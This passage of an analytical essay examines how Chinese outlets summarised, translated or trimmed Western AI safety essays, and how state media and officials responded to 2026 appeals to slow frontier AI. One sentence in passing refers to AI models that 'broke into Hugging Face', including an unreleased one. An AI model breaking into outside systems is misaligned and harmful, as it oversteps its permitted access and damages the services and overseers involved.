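Amodei's views on China had caused much less trouble in January, when he published another essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". The essay supported export controls and described the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, but a popular WeChat account, AI Era (新智元), summarised it respectfully and called him "gentle and elegant". This example comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a study by a GovAI fellow that AI Frontiers published on 18 May 2026.

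The study covers mainland reactions to four texts, which its author chose as recent Western essays relevant to the safety of advanced AI. Of the other three, "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for an American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discusses how states might deter each other from building superintelligence. "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues presents a scenario of a race between the United States and China. All four texts predicted superintelligence within a few years and treated competition with China as a central theme. They are therefore a hard test of what Chinese editors would print about China, but they are not typical of writing on AI safety.

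The author classed 85% (about 52) of 61 primary sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. The author also calls the general response "sympathetic", but the percentage does not measure sympathy, since a writer may summarize an essay neutrally just to save time. The author estimates that "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology" each probably reached more than a million readers, although only six items had more than 100,000 views. Some of the interest had little to do with safety. "Situational Awareness" received a second wave of attention about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money.

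Only 43% of the sources, about 26, mentioned competition between the United States and China. The figure was 60% for articles on "AI 2027" and 18% for those on "The Adolescence of Technology". Each had slightly more than 20 articles, so the difference is between roughly a dozen articles and four, and a few different editorial decisions could have changed the percentages noticeably. Some translations clearly removed references to the Chinese Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a financial site, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat.

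The author thinks individual editors and contributors probably chose most of these cuts themselves. The original essays were freely accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese writers directly discussed what they said about China. Free access is good evidence that the essays were not banned, but outlets could still have been told how to describe them. The variation between outlets is better evidence that editors made the choices, because a general order would presumably have produced more uniform results. The author also suggests that readers were more interested in technology than in geopolitics. That could explain why a short summary left out geopolitics, but not why a nearly complete translation omitted only the paragraph about the Party.

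In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, an article for the American legal site Lawfare, Wang (2026) gives reasons to think state control is behind such choices. Censors have removed articles asking the government to allow foreign AI tools, and the authorities suspended the account of the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan after she criticised surveillance. Company founders have also learned that appearing too independent is dangerous. None of Wang's examples involves a warning about machines escaping human control, and she acknowledges that concerns about jobs and scams can appear in public. Her argument is therefore compatible with the study's, because an editor who has seen others lose their accounts does not need an order to delete a sentence about the Party, but has much less reason to delete one about superintelligence.

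The study found that state-affiliated interest was limited to The Paper, which covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank, which discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". This finding depends on which outlets count as state-affiliated. The author lists 21st Century Business Herald among the technology and financial outlets that covered all four essays extensively, but the newspaper belongs to a media group under the Communist Party in Guangdong province. Central state media may well have ignored the essays, but business newspapers owned by the Party or the government covered them.

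In January, many commercial accounts reported Amodei's warnings about AI but left out his hostility to China. In September, the Global Times focused on that hostility and gave little attention to the warnings. Readers of either could have missed that Amodei held both views at once.

### Whether state media gave later appeals more room

News reports give some support to the idea that state media had more freedom by 2026. At least two state-owned outlets reported "Pacing the Frontier" in Chinese within a day, and The Paper printed arguments from the appeal's supporters without a rebuttal. No report by The Paper on either 2023 text has turned up. But China Youth Daily had apparently reported the pause letter in Chinese within days, and articles from July 2026 are much easier to find than those from March 2023. The apparent increase in coverage may be mostly because more of the recent reports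 have survived.

In 2023, state newspapers published opinion pieces including a column demanding a pause, Gong's qualified defence of the letter, and Zeng Yi's arguments in both Chinese and English. No comparable case for slowing AI has turned up in state media from 2026. The Global Times also began with critics in 2023, but it later gave Zeng an article of his own. The main difference was that Beijing apparently took no public position on the pause letter, whereas two ministries condemned the new appeals in September 2026.

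Chinese officials kept discussing the dangers of AI even as discussion of slowing it narrowed. On 10 September, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. Four days later, the Foreign Ministry complained of "fear-mongering". The state security minister's essay on six risks appeared the same weekend as Amodei's. Sheehan had observed in 2024 that AI safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition. An official could therefore warn about AI and reject an American proposal to slow it without seeing a contradiction.

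China's position in the industry had also changed, which makes a direct comparison with 2023 unreliable. In 2023 Zhou Hongyi could say that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4 and had nothing to pause. By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford figures reported by Euronews in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). A limit on the most advanced models might now apply to Chinese laboratories almost immediately. China had also launched its own international AI organisation in Shanghai on 17 July, with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Eleven days later "Pacing the Frontier" asked Washington to support a different international effort.

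Chinese opponents of a slowdown disagreed about what the smaller gap meant. Qi cited the 2.7% as the reason Americans were anxious. According to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), Huawei chairman Eric Xu argued that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones were reporting and should build faster. Both may be right if the worst problems appear first in models that American companies have not released, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. But Xu's argument holds only until Chinese laboratories reach that level and have the same risks, which will happen sooner if they build faster.

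The essays in the AI Frontiers study are also imperfect substitutes for petitions. A petition has a signature count and a demand that companies or governments can answer, so a news site can report it in a paragraph, as Yicai did. An essay gives editors thousands of words to select from, which makes selective omission easier. None of the four essays had Chinese signatories whose names an editor might promote or remove. The study includes no coverage from 2023, so it cannot show whether Chinese media became more open.

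Gao Wen's recent remarks show why mentions of danger are a poor measure of support for slowing AI. Five years after co-writing the paper on self-improving AI and catastrophe, he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He still wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy. The quotations come from *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report.
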